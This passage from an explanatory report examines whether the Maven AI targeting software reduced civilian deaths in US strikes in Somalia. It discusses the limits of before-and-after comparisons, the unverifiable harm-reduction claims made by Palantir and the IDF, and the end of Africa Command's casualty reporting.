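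The rise in recorded civilian deaths after Maven arrived counts against any claim that introducing the software was enough to reduce them. But a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that Maven caused the rise, or rule out that even more civilians would have died without it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, and the military's answer about al-Rawi suggests that it may not always know which strikes those were.

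Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told him that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked the company's emphasis on civilian protection to the political challenge it faces in Washington. The IDF has also said that its tools reduced collateral damage. Palantir and the IDF both have an interest in making these claims, which nobody can check without data on comparable strikes. The Somali figures are a poor guide to current tools because Maven's first detectors were crude and were right less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain.

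Repeating the analysis with newer software would be difficult. According to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026), the United States had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year by 3 December, but its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.
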